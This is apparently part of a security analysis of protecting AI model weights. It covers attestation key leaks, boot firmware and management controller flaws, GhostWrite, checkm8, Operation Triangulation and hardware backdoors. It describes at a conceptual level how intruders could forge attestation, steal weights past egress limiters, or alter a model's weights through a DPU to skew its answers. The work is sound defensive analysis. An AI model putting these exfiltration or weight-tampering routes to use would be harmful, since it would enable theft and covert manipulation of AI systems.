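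An operator with its own well-guarded data centre can mostly accept this weakness. The SL5 draft requires two authorised people to be present in secure areas at all times and everyone to enter through interlocking doors. An intruder would have to get past these measures and work inside a server. The fall in the equipment's cost to $1,000 makes little difference, because the draft assumes attackers with budgets of up to $1 billion, who could always have afforded it. The remaining risks are cooperating insiders and servers altered before delivery.

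However, guarding the building doesn't protect against a forged report signed with a key from a server elsewhere. Suppose the service that releases the weights' decryption key accepts any up-to-date Intel machine. An attacker could buy a similar server and extract its attestation key at home. After breaking into the operator's network, the attacker could use that key to pose as a genuine machine and request the decryption key, without physical access to the operator's hardware. The operator can prevent this by accepting only chips on its own list, which is easy for a company that knows which servers it bought.

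The exclusion is a bigger problem for a company that rents its machines. The trusted execution environment can still protect the company's weights from other tenants and the provider's remote administrators, apart from flaws such as RMPocalypse. But anyone with physical access may be able to read secrets, so the company has to trust the provider's technicians and building security. That may be acceptable with a large cloud provider and a strong contract, but it is much less so on a marketplace where unknown people offer their own servers, because the owner can attach an interposer in private.

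Chuang and colleagues report that some services now verify that a server is in a recognised cloud facility, or accept only listed processors. *TEE Anchor* proposes endorsement by an organisation to mitigate physical attacks. These remedies are sensible but depend on someone to vouch for the machine's surroundings. Attestation was supposed to let customers rely on the chip and its vendor without trusting the machine's operator, but they still need to trust the operator where physical attacks are concerned.

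### What changes when an attestation key leaks

After an ordinary firmware flaw, the vendor issues an update and customers stop accepting reports from older versions. A leaked attestation key defeats this process because anyone who has it can sign a false report that lists the latest version and passes verification. Updating the real machine doesn't help as long as verifiers still accept the leaked key.

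The vendor can revoke a leaked attestation key by declaring it invalid, and verifiers check for such declarations. But someone first has to discover the leak. If a key leaks on 1 March, the vendor learns of it on 1 June and customers refresh their revocation lists once a week, forged reports can pass for up to 99 days. Nobody can tell from the signatures alone which reports from that period were true. If an owner released the decryption key for model weights in response to a false report, revoking the attestation key doesn't undo that, and the thief may already have copied the weights.

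Revoking one key also provides little protection if the attack works on every processor of the same type. An attacker whose stolen Intel key was revoked could attach the interposer to another machine and extract its key.

AMD's versioned keys were supposed to limit the damage from compromised firmware. Shen and Qin showed in 2026 that this protection fails on Milan, the first generation of AMD server chips with SEV-SNP. They first used a flaw in firmware loading, which AMD had disclosed in 2021, to run their own code on the Secure Processor. AMD had responded to the flaw by raising the version number, so that an attacker running old firmware would get only old keys. But the researchers found that the fuses holding the root seed were protected against reading but not writing, which let them recover the seed. They could then forge reports for any firmware version, including ones AMD had not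 released.

AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need for action, because the attack depends on first exploiting the older flaw. This answer is weak because the versioned keys are meant to stop an attacker who controls old firmware from impersonating new firmware, and AMD had relied on them to contain that older flaw. The experiments covered one Milan model, and the paper does not claim that later generations have the same weakness.

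A list of approved chips protects against a key stolen from someone else's server, but it would not stop this attack. An intruder who controls an approved Milan server may be able to extract its seed without opening the case, then impersonate the server from elsewhere. To rule this out, an owner would have to stop accepting Milan processors. The intruder does need a way to rewrite the memory chip that holds the server's firmware. Shen and Qin did this through the management controller, a small separate computer on the server board that administrators use for remote maintenance.

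## Management controllers and boot firmware in servers

The management controller that Shen and Qin used to replace a server's firmware is one of several components that run beneath the operating system and can override it. An intruder may use these components to reach model weights. An owner may also be tempted to put a rule in one of them so that the operating system can't break it.

### The computers beneath the operating system

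A baseboard management controller (BMC) has its own processor, memory and operating system, and usually its own network port. It runs whenever the server is connected to power, even if the server is switched off. Administrators use it to restart the server, watch its screen, attach a virtual disk or install new firmware. Anyone else who gains access to it can do the same, and the server's operating system can't stop them.

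Some servers also have a data processing unit (DPU), a chip with its own processors that takes over work such as handling network traffic. It does this quickly by using direct memory access, reading and writing the server's memory without involving programs on the main processor. A circuit called an IOMMU can restrict which parts of memory each device may reach, but only if the firmware and operating system switch it on and configure it properly.

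UEFI firmware starts the server by setting up the memory and devices, then loading the operating system. It also performs Secure Boot, which checks the signatures on the software that runs next. These checks run as firmware code, although people often count Secure Boot as a hardware protection.

In *Broken Trust*, Matrosov and Pagani (2026) counted 8.9 million lines of C code in a management controller's software and 7.1 million in a laptop's UEFI firmware. They counted 6.5 million in a Linux kernel with default settings, which leave out most of the kernel's 40 million lines. Their company, Binarly, is a firmware analysis business, so it has an interest in making firmware look large. Even so, moving a rule from the kernel into either kind of firmware clearly wouldn't shrink the trusted code much, if at all.

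### An overflow in network boot

Data centres often start servers over the network, using a method called PXE, so that staff can install an operating system on many machines at once. This requires the firmware to have its own network software. For IPv6, Quarkslab's *PixieFail* lists separate protocols for obtaining an address, looking up server names and downloading files. All of them handle data from other machines before the operating system's defences are running.

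Most of this code comes from EDK II, an open-source project that the TianoCore community maintains. AMI, Insyde and Phoenix, which supply firmware to hardware makers, build on it, as does Microsoft's Project Mu. On 22 October 2026, TianoCore published an advisory about CVE-2026-97631, a flaw in EDK II's PXE driver, and rated its severity 9.5 out of 10.

During a network boot, the driver listens for ICMP messages, which report delivery errors, and copies each one into a 504-byte field without correctly limiting how much it copies. It also miscalculates where to put the data when a message comes in several pieces, according to Infobae's *Investigadores de Google y Anthropic detectaron falla de seguridad* (2026), which paraphrases the advisory. After copying each piece, the driver moves forward by the total length so far instead of that piece's length.

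Suppose a 600-byte message arrives in three pieces of 200 bytes. The third piece should start at byte 400, and copying should stop at byte 504. But the driver moves forward by 200 bytes and then by 400, so it copies the third piece to byte 600, in memory that belongs to something else.

The simplest result is a crash that stops the server from starting. An attacker who knows the exact firmware build can also overwrite the neighbouring memory with a forged "event", a record that tells the firmware which code to run next. The attacker's code then runs with the processor's highest ordinary privileges. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) notes that firmware at this stage lacks the protections that most operating systems use to limit the damage from such errors.

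The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that Google's researchers used the flaw to bypass Secure Boot in a laboratory. Their code repaired the corrupted memory to prevent a crash, then altered the firmware's signature checks. The machine started an unsigned operating system while Secure Boot was still switched on.

Secure Boot can't prevent this because the faulty driver is a legitimate part of the signed firmware, as TecnoAndroid's *Firmware UEFI, falla nascosta da 16 anni espone i server* points out. Measurement can't prevent it either. The TPM, the security chip that records what a server has loaded, receives the correct hash of the firmware, and the attack then changes only the copy in memory. After that, the attacker controls the code that takes later measurements and can falsify them.

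This also threatens encrypted disks. Many servers keep the disk's key in the TPM, which releases it only if the measurements so far are correct. HD Moore, a security researcher quoted by Infobae, warned that the attacker takes over while the boot process can still use the TPM, and that the attacker might use it to break the encryption. If the disk holds model weights, the attacker may be able to read them without waiting for the model to run. Attacks such as Fabricked need control of the host's start-up to defeat confidential virtual machines.

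The injected code runs only once and disappears at the next restart. During that one run, however, it can install other malware that stays.

### Which servers were exposed

The flaw affects a machine only while it boots over the network, so a server that always starts from its own disk is safe even if its firmware contains the faulty driver. TechRadar's headline, *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable*, therefore goes further than the evidence. Clubic, a French technology site, wrote in late October that nobody knew how many servers were affected.

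Intel said it had found no vulnerable products among those it still supports. According to ServerNews' *В UEFI найдена критическая уязвимость*, Intel leaves the component out of its own reference code, but board makers may add it. Arm said the flaw did not apply directly to its products. AMD, AMI, Phoenix, Microsoft and Amazon had not answered Ars Technica's questions when it published its investigation, Clubic reports.

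Accounts differ on how close an attacker has to be. Infobae, paraphrasing the advisory, says the attacker can send the message from any distance, as long as it reaches the machine's address. ServerNews says that in practice the attacker needs access to the local network. Both can be right, because the driver accepts a message from anywhere, but a well-run data centre blocks outside traffic to machines that are still booting.

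That does little to reassure someone guarding weights, whose main worry is an intruder who is already inside. Large computing clusters often network-boot their machines at every start. An intruder who controls one server could wait for neighbouring servers to restart and attack them as they boot, without needing any of their passwords. The owner can prevent this immediately by switching off network boot on machines that don't need it and isolating the boot network for those that do.

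No real attacks had been reported by 2 December, though ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) noted that exploit code had reportedly appeared in three public repositories.

### The flaw's age and its discovery

News reports put the flaw's age at 16 years in October and 18 in December. According to The Hacker News, the first figure counts from November 2010, when new code carried the error into the part of the driver that handles IPv6. Google and Anthropic traced the faulty length calculation back to April 2008, so 18 years is the better figure.

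AI's role also became clear only later. TianoCore's advisory credits two people, Dan Holmes-Mitra of Google and Alex Matrosov, by then at Anthropic, with discovering the flaw and recommending the fix, according to the Albanian news report *Defekt kritik në firmware-in UEFI lejon ekzekutimin e kodit*. In late November both companies reported that AI models had found the flaw independently.

Google's came first, in May. Its firmware security team used a pipeline built on Google's Gemini models. The pipeline compares candidate flaws, removes duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, and then an engineer looks at the result. The team then built the attack against Secure Boot.

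Anthropic's model found the flaw in early September by reading the code, without crash reports or testing tools. The Hacker News adds that the model wrote a fix, tests, versions of the fix for older releases and rules for detecting attacks, and that Anthropic's researchers checked all of these before sending the fix to TianoCore. Anthropic writes in *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) that it found the flaw "working with an internal research model".

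These accounts don't conflict with the advisory, which credits the people who reported the flaw but not the tools they used. But both companies sell AI models, and outsiders can't tell how much direction the researchers gave the models. At least the flaw and the fix are real, since TianoCore accepted both.

Quarkslab's researchers had already examined the same network code, and in January 2024 they disclosed nine flaws in it, which they named PixieFail. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, warned that the flaws could be in many products because many vendors copy this code into their own firmware and pass it on to others. The older error remained in the code after this disclosure. The package had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023, and in February 2026 TianoCore ranked it as the most important of its unmaintained packages.

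Although many companies used the open code, each could assume that another was looking after it. Buying servers from two makers would not have guaranteed protection, because both might have used the same driver. The driver's flaw is therefore a common-cause flaw, like one that weakens two limiters in series.

### From the fix to the server

Matrosov and Holmes-Mitra had planned to keep the flaw secret until January 2027 so that hardware makers could prepare updates. But in September 2026 an AMI engineer submitted a fix on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, where anyone could see which lines were wrong. Desde Linux's *Un fallo en el arranque PXE permite eludir Secure Boot* describes this as an accident.

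| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | Google finds the flaw |
| Early September | Anthropic finds it independently |
| September | AMI's submission makes it public |
| 15 October | TianoCore merges the fix into EDK II |
| 22 October | TianoCore publishes its advisory |
| 11–13 November | Dates of HPE's first fixed firmware |
| January 2027 | Original date for disclosure |

The early exposure did harm because attackers could study the fix before anyone could install it. For HPE's customers, that period lasted at least six weeks. But secrecy until January would also have been risky. Two teams had found the flaw within about four months of each other, so a malicious third team with similar tools might have found it too, while administrators had no reason to switch off network boot.

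The fix is simple. It limits the copy, corrects the position and cuts off messages that are too long. Unlike fixes for some earlier boot flaws, it does not require new Secure Boot keys. But before it reaches a server, AMI or another firmware supplier has to add it to its own version of the code, and the server maker has to build and test an update for each model. The owner then has to install the update, which usually means restarting the machine.

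AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026) gives the dates of HPE's updates, and IlSoftware.it reports that Supermicro had also released some updates. Anthropic expects the remaining updates to take months. Servers that their makers no longer support may never get an update. In the meantime, the German hosting company Hetzner advised customers on 28 October not to restart machines that use PXE.

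HPE released its first updates less than a month after the fix was merged. Other repairs have taken much longer. Suhanov (2026), in *CVE-2024-13745, EDK II*, describes errors in how the firmware measures a disk's partition table, the record of how the disk is divided. He reported them privately in December 2024 and published the details seventeen months later, when he still knew of no fix.

In another case, a researcher at the security company Eclypsium found that an attacker could bypass Secure Boot using the UEFI Shell, a command line that runs before the operating system. According to Sarvepalli (2026), writing for CERT/CC, AMI and Cisco were notified on 8 April, and AMI confirmed the next day that its firmware was affected. CERT/CC also reports that the server maker Gigabyte planned to release its update by mid-July. Cisco's statement that its servers had a variant of the flaw is dated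 7 September, 152 days after the notice.

As with FPGA bitstreams, a new version doesn't protect servers that still accept the old one. Ars Technica's *Microsoft’s Secure Boot has been broken for a decade* (2026) reports that the security company ESET found 11 boot programs with known defects, at least one of them from 2013, that still carried valid Microsoft signatures. An attacker could load one of these on a fully updated machine and use its defect to bypass Secure Boot.

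Consumer devices do worse. Tom's Hardware's *A wireless device exploit uncovered 11 years ago still hasn't been fixed* covers a study of 24 wireless products with a flaw that researchers disclosed in 2014. Their makers had fixed only four, on average 9.6 years after the disclosure. This is poor evidence about data centres, because server makers have customers with more leverage, but it is relevant to anyone who builds a limiter from a cheap network device.

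### A login bypass in the management controller

AMI also writes MegaRAC, the software in many server makers' management controllers. In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC with the maximum severity score of 10. The controller accepts some requests without a password when they arrive over an internal connection from the server it manages. It identified these requests partly by a header, a line of text that the sender writes, so an attacker on the network could forge the header and create an administrator account.

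This is a missing check like the ones in Caliptra and in AMD's loader firmware, but it's easier to exploit because the attacker doesn't need to know the firmware build, corrupt any memory or wait for a restart. With the new account, the attacker can install malware, replace the firmware, or keep restarting the server so that nobody can use it. An intruder who has already taken over the server can also attack the controller from inside the server, then stay in the controller after the owner erases the server's disks.

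AMI issued a fix that month, which server makers again had to build into their own updates. On 25 June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and gave federal agencies three weeks to act. It was the first management controller flaw in the catalogue. CISA did not publish who the attackers were or what they did. The listing is still better evidence of danger than a severity score, because it means somebody used the flaw in a real attack.

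A management controller is a clear example of a protection that adds a target. Owners install it to recover a server after its software fails, and it does that well. But it also adds a login page that the server would not otherwise have, and logging in there gives more control over the server than most accounts on the server itself. The cheapest defence is a separate management network that only a few administrators' machines can reach, though this does not stop an attack from the server itself.

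### Changing a model's answers through the hardware

In a demonstration that CNN reported in October 2026, Eclypsium used this kind of access to attack AI models on an Nvidia platform. According to Scripps News, which carried the report, the researchers remotely altered a model's weights and greatly increased the probability it gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model on the altered hardware told someone with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

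The attacker starts on a network that can reach the DPU or the management controller. With control of the DPU, they can read and change code and data in the server's memory. The attack takes less than a minute, and the person using the model sees nothing unusual. HD Moore had disclosed several new flaws in management controllers that summer, which an attacker could use to gain access.

The attack works only if certain security settings are off. Nvidia called the scenarios "hypothetical" and said that they contained nothing new to the industry and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agreed that protections exist, but said their effect depends on how the owner configures and uses them. Eclypsium sells products for checking firmware, so it benefits from the publicity. Two outside hardware experts CNN consulted found the work credible, and one, Joe FitzPatrick,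 said the attack was fundamentally the same as any other attack through direct memory access.

Nvidia's reply is correct, but the owner still has to know whether the protection is actually on. The Hacker News' *New UEFI Flaw Enables Early-Boot DMA Attacks* (2025) describes motherboards from ASRock, ASUS, Gigabyte and MSI whose firmware reported memory protection as active during start-up but had never enabled the IOMMU. Most of the boards were for desktop computers, and the attacker had to plug in a malicious device. In a server with a DPU, though, a device with direct memory access is already installed, and an intruder may be able to take it over remotely.

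The demonstration shows that the attack is possible on a badly configured system, but CNN's report doesn't say how common the unsafe settings are in real data centres.

### Weights behind a separate limiter

The EDK II flaw can give an intruder control of the servers, but it doesn't defeat a limiter on the outgoing cable. The intruder could read the weights but would still need 116 days to send 1 TB at 100 kB/s. The flaw would matter much more if the limiter were an ordinary server that booted over the network, because the intruder could replace the program that counts the bytes. Limiters built from an FPGA or a microcontroller normally contain no UEFI firmware.

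Slow firmware repairs weaken the limiter indirectly, because malware that has moved into the firmware may survive when the owner reinstalls the servers. Cisco issued its statement 152 days after it was notified, which is longer than the 116 days the limiter provides. An owner who finds such malware shouldn't wait for an update and may have to disconnect the outgoing link or replace the machines.

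The MegaRAC flaw is more dangerous to this arrangement, because a management controller usually has its own cable. If the management network reaches the outside without passing through the limiter, an intruder could copy weights from the server to the controller and send them out over that network. Even a 100 Mbit/s link could carry 1 TB out in 22 hours. The owner has to keep the management network entirely inside the protected area or route its outgoing traffic through the limiter too. The limiter also shouldn't have a management controller of its own.

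The attacker in Eclypsium's scenario controls the DPU, and could use the same access to switch off a traffic limit there and read the weights from memory. The DPU may look like a convenient place for the limit because network traffic already passes through it, but a limit in a separate device further along the cable would still slow the theft.

Upload limits don't protect against the other half of Eclypsium's demonstration, altering a model's weights, because the altered model's replies are of normal length and stay within the limit. Anthropic's prototype for checking that outputs come from a particular set of weights is closer to what an owner would need, provided the check runs on a machine the intruder doesn't control.

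## Flaws that are fixed in the chip at manufacture

An update can fix the EDK II flaw, though it may take months to reach some servers. No update can correct a flaw in a chip's circuits or boot ROM, such as Starbleed. The owner can only switch off the faulty part, block access to it or replace the chip. The first two options depend on what the designers built around the flaw.

### How GhostWrite got past memory protection

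For security, an ordinary processor's circuits limit which memory each program can reach. Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical addresses, the real locations in memory. It follows tables that the operating system maintains, so a program can't reach memory that its tables don't list. Without this limit, any program could read another user's data or alter the operating system.

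The C910, a processor from the Alibaba subsidiary T-Head, has instructions that skip address translation. *RISCover* (Thomas, García Arribas and colleagues, 2025) explains that these instructions treat the address as a physical one, so an ordinary program can write a byte of its choice anywhere in memory. The CISPA researchers named the flaw GhostWrite and disclosed it in August 2024.

The researchers used GhostWrite to alter the running Linux kernel so that it treated them as the administrator. This took less than a second and worked every time on three circuit boards. With more effort, they could also read all of the memory in 32 to 94 seconds, even from inside a container, which separates programs on a shared machine. A processor controls attached devices by writing to certain physical addresses, and the researchers confirmed with a voltmeter that GhostWrite could change the signals on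 a board's output pins this way. If a limiter ran on a C910, an intruder who got any small program running on that chip could also take over the network port.

On a server, the flaw gives an ordinary user full control, as do the 948 Linux flaws that OpenAI reported. Few companies are likely to run a large model on a C910, so this chip poses little danger to model weights. The case is more useful as evidence of how such a flaw escapes notice and what an owner can do about it.

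### Finding errors by comparing processors

The C910 follows RISC-V, an open standard that specifies what each instruction must do, so two processors that support the same instruction should produce the same result. CISPA's tool, RISCover, sends the same short random program to several processors and looks for one whose result differs from the majority. This method, called differential testing, doesn't require the chip's source code or a perfect model of its behaviour. Michael Schwarz, who leads the research group, told Michely (2024, *GhostWrite vulnerability breaks integrity of T-Head RISC-V CPU*) that it is like typing "0000" into five hotel safes. If four stay locked and one opens, something is wrong with that one.

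By 2025 the team had tested eight processor models from three makers. Most test programs were three instructions long. The tool more often chose instructions that real software seldom uses, because makers probably test those less. To identify them, the team had counted 1.36 billion instructions in Debian Linux packages. The tool ignored instructions whose results normally vary, such as those that read a cycle counter. All tests ran with ordinary user privileges, so an unprivileged attacker could also trigger any fault the tool found.

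The tool detected GhostWrite within a second. Given the same instruction and an invalid address, T-Head's C906 reported a memory error, three other processors rejected the instruction as illegal, and the C910 reported no error. The researchers then varied the address by hand, and the kernel crashed. The same tests exposed other serious faults.

| Fault | Processor | Time to find it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
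| A program can write to any physical memory (GhostWrite) | T-Head C910 and C920 | Under 1 second | Disable the vector instructions |
| A program can halt the processor | T-Head C906 | Under 2 minutes | None |
| A program can halt the processor | T-Head C908 | Under 15 minutes | Disable the vector instructions |
| A program can halt the processor | SpacemiT X60 | Under 50 minutes | Disable the vector instructions |
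| Some attempts to store 0 store −1 | SiFive U54 on one maker's board | Under 5 seconds | Firmware update |

The last fault was in the board's firmware, so it was the only one that an update could correct.

Reading the C910's published source code would not have revealed GhostWrite, because T-Head left out the vector unit, the part that processes many values at once. A formal proof about the published design would have missed the flaw for the same reason. An owner who relies on an open design therefore needs evidence that the maker built the chip from that design and nothing else. The C906 fault is in the public source, and Thomas and colleagues reproduced it in a simulation, so a suitable test could have caught it before manufacture. They also ran Cascade, a leading tool for testing processor source code, on 64 processor cores for 14 days, and it found neither fault.

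Real chips also run tests much faster. The simulated C910 ran 26 instructions a second, while the two physical processors in the speed test averaged about 18,000 and 59,000. But this kind of testing requires a manufactured chip. If the maker produces a small batch of samples first, it can still correct the design before selling any chips.

Differential testing can't detect a mistake that all the processors share, and different makers sometimes make the same one. On three T-Head processors and the SpacemiT X60, reading from certain invalid addresses left the program stuck until an interrupt arrived. The method also needs several independent products that follow the same specification. An owner with two limiters from different makers could send both the same random packets and compare what each lets out. This would reveal a mistake in one of them, but not an omission in the makers' shared requirements.

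### Why only disabling the feature helped

Intel and AMD can correct many processor errors with microcode, but Thomas and colleagues note that the simpler RISC-V chips can't be corrected this way. Blocking the dangerous addresses in the operating system's page tables doesn't help either, because GhostWrite bypasses those tables. The remaining option was to turn off the C910's vector unit, which makes the processor reject all vector instructions, including the correct ones.

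In September 2024, developers posted to the linux-riscv mailing list a Linux patch that does this, and Linux has included the measure since version 6.14. Scaleway, a cloud company that rents out C910 servers, had to tell customers how to install the change themselves.

Losing the vector unit slowed memory copying on the C910 by up to 33% and filling memory with a fixed value by up to 8%. Tom's Hardware's *GhostWrite vulnerability exploits architectural bug in RISC-V CPU to gain root access* reported an overhead of up to 77%, but in the 2025 paper that figure is for the C908, which doesn't have GhostWrite. These results are for single operations. The researchers could not measure the effect on a whole system because no Linux distribution yet used the vector instructions in its kernel and standard libraries. Software that depends on vector arithmetic, such as AI models, would probably slow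 down more.

Owners of the C906 have no such choice. Its faulty instructions belong to a set that T-Head added itself. T-Head documents the effect of switching that set off as undefined, and the researchers could not switch it off when they tried. A halted processor would at least stop the data in a limiter that all traffic has to pass through, but on a server the flaw lets anyone with an account stop the service.

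### checkm8 and the first code a phone runs

Boot ROM is also permanent, but it is software, so it can contain ordinary programming mistakes. Apple's boot ROM, for example, kept using a piece of memory after releasing it. In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, a program that exploits this mistake to run any code on the device before the signature checks can stop it.

CERT/CC lists seven generations of Apple chips, the A5 to the A11, as vulnerable to the same flaw. This covers the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X and some iPads, watches and Apple TV boxes. According to Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019), the previous boot ROM flaw of this kind became known nine years earlier, in 2010. Such discoveries may be rare, but one can affect every device a company has sold over several years.

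The attacker has to hold the device, connect it to a computer and start it in a recovery mode. The effect ends at the next restart, because the chip then runs its original boot code and checks signatures as usual. The attacker also cannot reach data protected by the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor in the chip that guards encryption keys, without the owner's PIN or fingerprint. CERT/CC knew of no practical fix and said the only sure remedy was to replace the device.

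For a limiter or a server in a guarded building, the need for physical access removes much of the danger. The remaining risk is greatest while the device is in transit or under repair. Someone who intercepts it then can't leave altered firmware behind using this kind of flaw alone, because the next normal start would reject it. But they can copy any secret that the main processor can read, and a stolen key remains useful after a restart. The device's most valuable keys should therefore be stored where the boot code can't read them, as they were in Apple's chips with a Secure Enclave.

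A second such flaw, usbliter8, became public in 2026 and affects the A12 and A13, the two chip generations after those that checkm8 covers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*, the security firm Paradigm Shift found that the chips' USB controller, a ready-made block from Synopsys, could store incoming data in the wrong place and overwrite memory that the boot ROM was using. A memory guard could have prevented this, but Apple had not configured it to confine the controller at that stage of start-up.

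The controller's flaw is harmless on the A11 because the chip's USB software resets the storage address after every packet. The A14 and later chips appear to be protected by a correctly set memory guard. Any other company that uses the same controller also needs one of these safeguards, so the same flaw could affect otherwise unrelated products.

This attack also requires physical access and doesn't directly break the Secure Enclave, although Paradigm Shift warned that it makes further attacks on the Enclave easier. TechNadu's *Usbliter8 Exploit Targets Apple SecureROM in Older iPhones, iPhone XS–11* describes the affected devices as products from 2018 and 2019, but 9to5Mac also lists the ninth-generation iPad and the Studio Display monitor, which came out later with the same A13 chip. The flaw therefore kept appearing in new products, as could a flaw in an FPGA that is sold for many years.

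Both attacks used a recovery mode that lets owners restore a broken device. A limiter also needs a way to recover from a failed update. If its boot ROM contains a USB driver for this, the owner must permanently trust all of the driver's code. A simple limiter could omit the driver, and a technician would replace the memory chip after a failed update.

### Operation Triangulation and the unknown registers

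Flaws like these become a practical threat only if criminals or spies find them worth the effort to exploit. In 2023 the security company Kaspersky discovered that attackers had exploited this kind of flaw to infect the iPhones of its own staff, in a campaign it called Operation Triangulation. Three of its researchers described the attack as the most sophisticated chain of exploits they had ever seen (Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin, 2023).

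The attack began with an invisible iMessage attachment that required no action from the victim. It used four flaws that Apple did not know about. One of them, in the kernel, let the attackers read and write the phone's physical memory. On an older phone this would have given them complete control, but in recent iPhones the hardware also protects the most sensitive parts of kernel memory, including the tables that translate addresses. This protection is designed to work even after an intruder has broken the kernel, just as a limiter is designed to work even after an intruder has taken over the servers.

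The attackers bypassed the memory protection by using registers that no Apple software was known to use. A register here is a fixed address through which a processor sends commands to another part of the chip. The attackers wrote the data, its destination and a short check value to these registers, and the hardware then wrote the data to the protected memory. The flaw, CVE-2023-38606, affected Apple's A12 to A16 chips.

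Larin could not find the addresses in Apple's device descriptions, its published source code, the kernel or the firmware of other processors in the phone. He worked out that they belonged to the graphics coprocessor because they were close to its known registers, the attackers' code first powered it on, and accessing the addresses made it crash. The M1 chip in Apple's Macs had the same function, but macOS never used those addresses while he was monitoring them on a Mac.

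Kaspersky first thought the check value was a secret code to keep outsiders from using the function. In January 2024 it reported that the hardware specialist Hector Martin had recognised the value as an error-correcting code, which detects accidental changes in stored data. That suggests the registers gave engineers direct access to the processor's cache, a small fast memory, so they could test it. A forgotten test function is more likely than a deliberate backdoor, though the finding doesn't rule out a backdoor.

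Nobody outside the attackers' circle knows how they learned of it. They might have found it by experiment, but they would have needed to discover the right registers, their order of use, and a table of several hundred values for the check code. Apple might also have revealed it by accident in an early software release. Larin had once broken into a PlayStation disc drive that way, using registers that newer firmware had abandoned. He doubted that this had happened here, because the coprocessor was fairly new and he saw no sign that any released firmware had used the function. A leak or help from an insider would also fit the evidence, but nobody has published proof of either.

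Apple fixed this in software. iOS 16.6 added the registers' addresses to a list that the kernel checks before giving a program access to a physical address. Apple obscured the names of these entries, although other entries have names that explain their purpose. The registers are still in the chips, so the hardware protection now depends on the kernel enforcing that list. This fix could work because the attackers had to reach the registers through normal address translation, which GhostWrite bypasses.

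Larin and colleagues conclude that hardware protections are "useless" against a sophisticated attacker as long as the hardware contains features that bypass them. This slightly overstates the case, because the attackers had to obtain a fourth flaw and adapt it to five generations of chips, which most attackers could not have done. Such a barrier would be a good deal of help to a company that wants to keep its weights from ordinary criminals. But it only added work for the attackers who got through, and they are the kind that the SL5 draft is meant to stop.

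Undocumented functions are common, although most are probably harmless. Thomas and colleagues found almost 42 million undocumented instruction codes in SiFive's P550, apparently because the processor accepts many extra codes for ordinary instructions. Test functions are harder to avoid, because a factory needs a way to find defective chips. The buyer of a limiter should ask for a complete list of these test functions and for a fuse that permanently disables them after testing. If the maker offers a formal proof, it has to cover the test circuits, since a proof about the counter alone does not rule out other ways to access its stored value.

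### The cost of another manufacturing run

A chip maker that finds an error can correct the design and manufacture it again, which the industry calls a respin. This usually takes months and protects only future customers. Because a respin is expensive, makers have a strong reason to check their designs carefully beforehand, and most check more than an ordinary software company does. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey with 604 participants, puts verification at about half of project time.

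Even so, the first manufactured version of a chip is now rarely good enough. In Wilson Research Group surveys, summarised in Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*, 30 to 33% of chip projects succeeded on the first run between 2010 and 2020, except in 2018, when 26% did. The share then fell to 24% in 2022 and 14.4% in 2024. In 2026 it was 5%, according to Siemens EDA.

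The 95% may include chips without logic errors, because a first version can also fail if it uses too much power or has a fault in its analogue circuits. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* lists logic or functional errors as the most common cause of a further run in 2022, ahead of power and analogue faults. Siemens also sells verification software, so it benefits from figures that make the problem look serious. The fall of almost two thirds in two years may partly reflect a different mix of respondents, so the long decline is more convincing than the latest figure.

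A further run is partly good news, because it means the company found the error before selling the chip, or at least soon enough to correct later units. The surveys provide little evidence of how many security flaws remain in finished products, but they make it hard to argue that a design is free of errors just because its makers spent a long time checking it.

Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, written by the 2024 survey's author, reports that the decline has been worst among companies that used to buy their chips and now design their own, including the operators of the largest data centres. An AI company that made its own limiter chip would be in a similar position, although its chip would be far simpler than a modern processor.

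Processor makers also publish errata, lists of known defects in chips they have already sold. These help an owner choose a particular part, but they are a poor way to compare different makers' security, because most entries concern rare malfunctions rather than attacks, and a maker that looks harder for defects will have a longer list. Experienced makers still make serious errors. In the 1990s, an instruction in Intel's Pentium let any user freeze the machine, and researchers have found several security flaws in Intel and AMD processors since 2022.

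The owner of an FPGA can fix errors in the loaded circuit without paying for a respin, but not errors in the underlying chip. Siemens EDA reports that more FPGA bugs now reach production, and a team may check its first bitstream less thoroughly if it knows it can send out another.

Apple couldn't replace every phone that checkm8 affected, but a company with a few dozen limiters could replace all of them in days if it had spares of a different design in storage. The spares would need to avoid both the faulty chip and any licensed block that contains the flaw. Without such spares, the company would have to either cut off its customers or leave a known vulnerability in place until new hardware arrived.

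## Deliberate backdoors in chips and the means of detecting them

Most of the chip flaws described so far were probably mistakes, though nobody can be sure about the registers used in Operation Triangulation. A hardware backdoor is a flaw added deliberately. Backdoors matter especially to anyone guarding model weights, because the most capable likely thieves are states, which may be able to pressure a chip supplier into adding one.

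### Triggers, payloads and places to hide them

*A2* (Yang, Hicks et al., 2016) divides a hardware attack into a trigger and a payload. The trigger monitors wires and stored values inside the chip for a rare condition, and the payload is what the chip does when that condition occurs. In a limiter, the trigger might be a particular eight-byte value in an outgoing packet, and the payload might refill the token bucket or stop the counter. A backdoor that is always active, such as a random number generator that produces keys its maker can guess, needs no trigger.

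Many parties handle a chip before it reaches its owner, and the checks that could find a backdoor depend on where someone added it.

| Where | Who could add it | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Purchased design block | The block's supplier | Reading its source code |
| Design software | The tool's vendor, or someone who has tampered with the tool | Checking the resulting gates against the source code with a different tool |
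| Layout | The contractor who arranges the gates and wires | Checking the layout against the list of gates |
| Foundry, the factory that makes the chip | An insider there, or the factory itself | Comparing images of the finished chip with the layout |
| Board assembly and transport | Factory staff, or someone who intercepts the delivery | Comparing the board with its plans |
| FPGA bitstream | Anyone who can write to the configuration memory | Comparing the stored file with the reviewed one |

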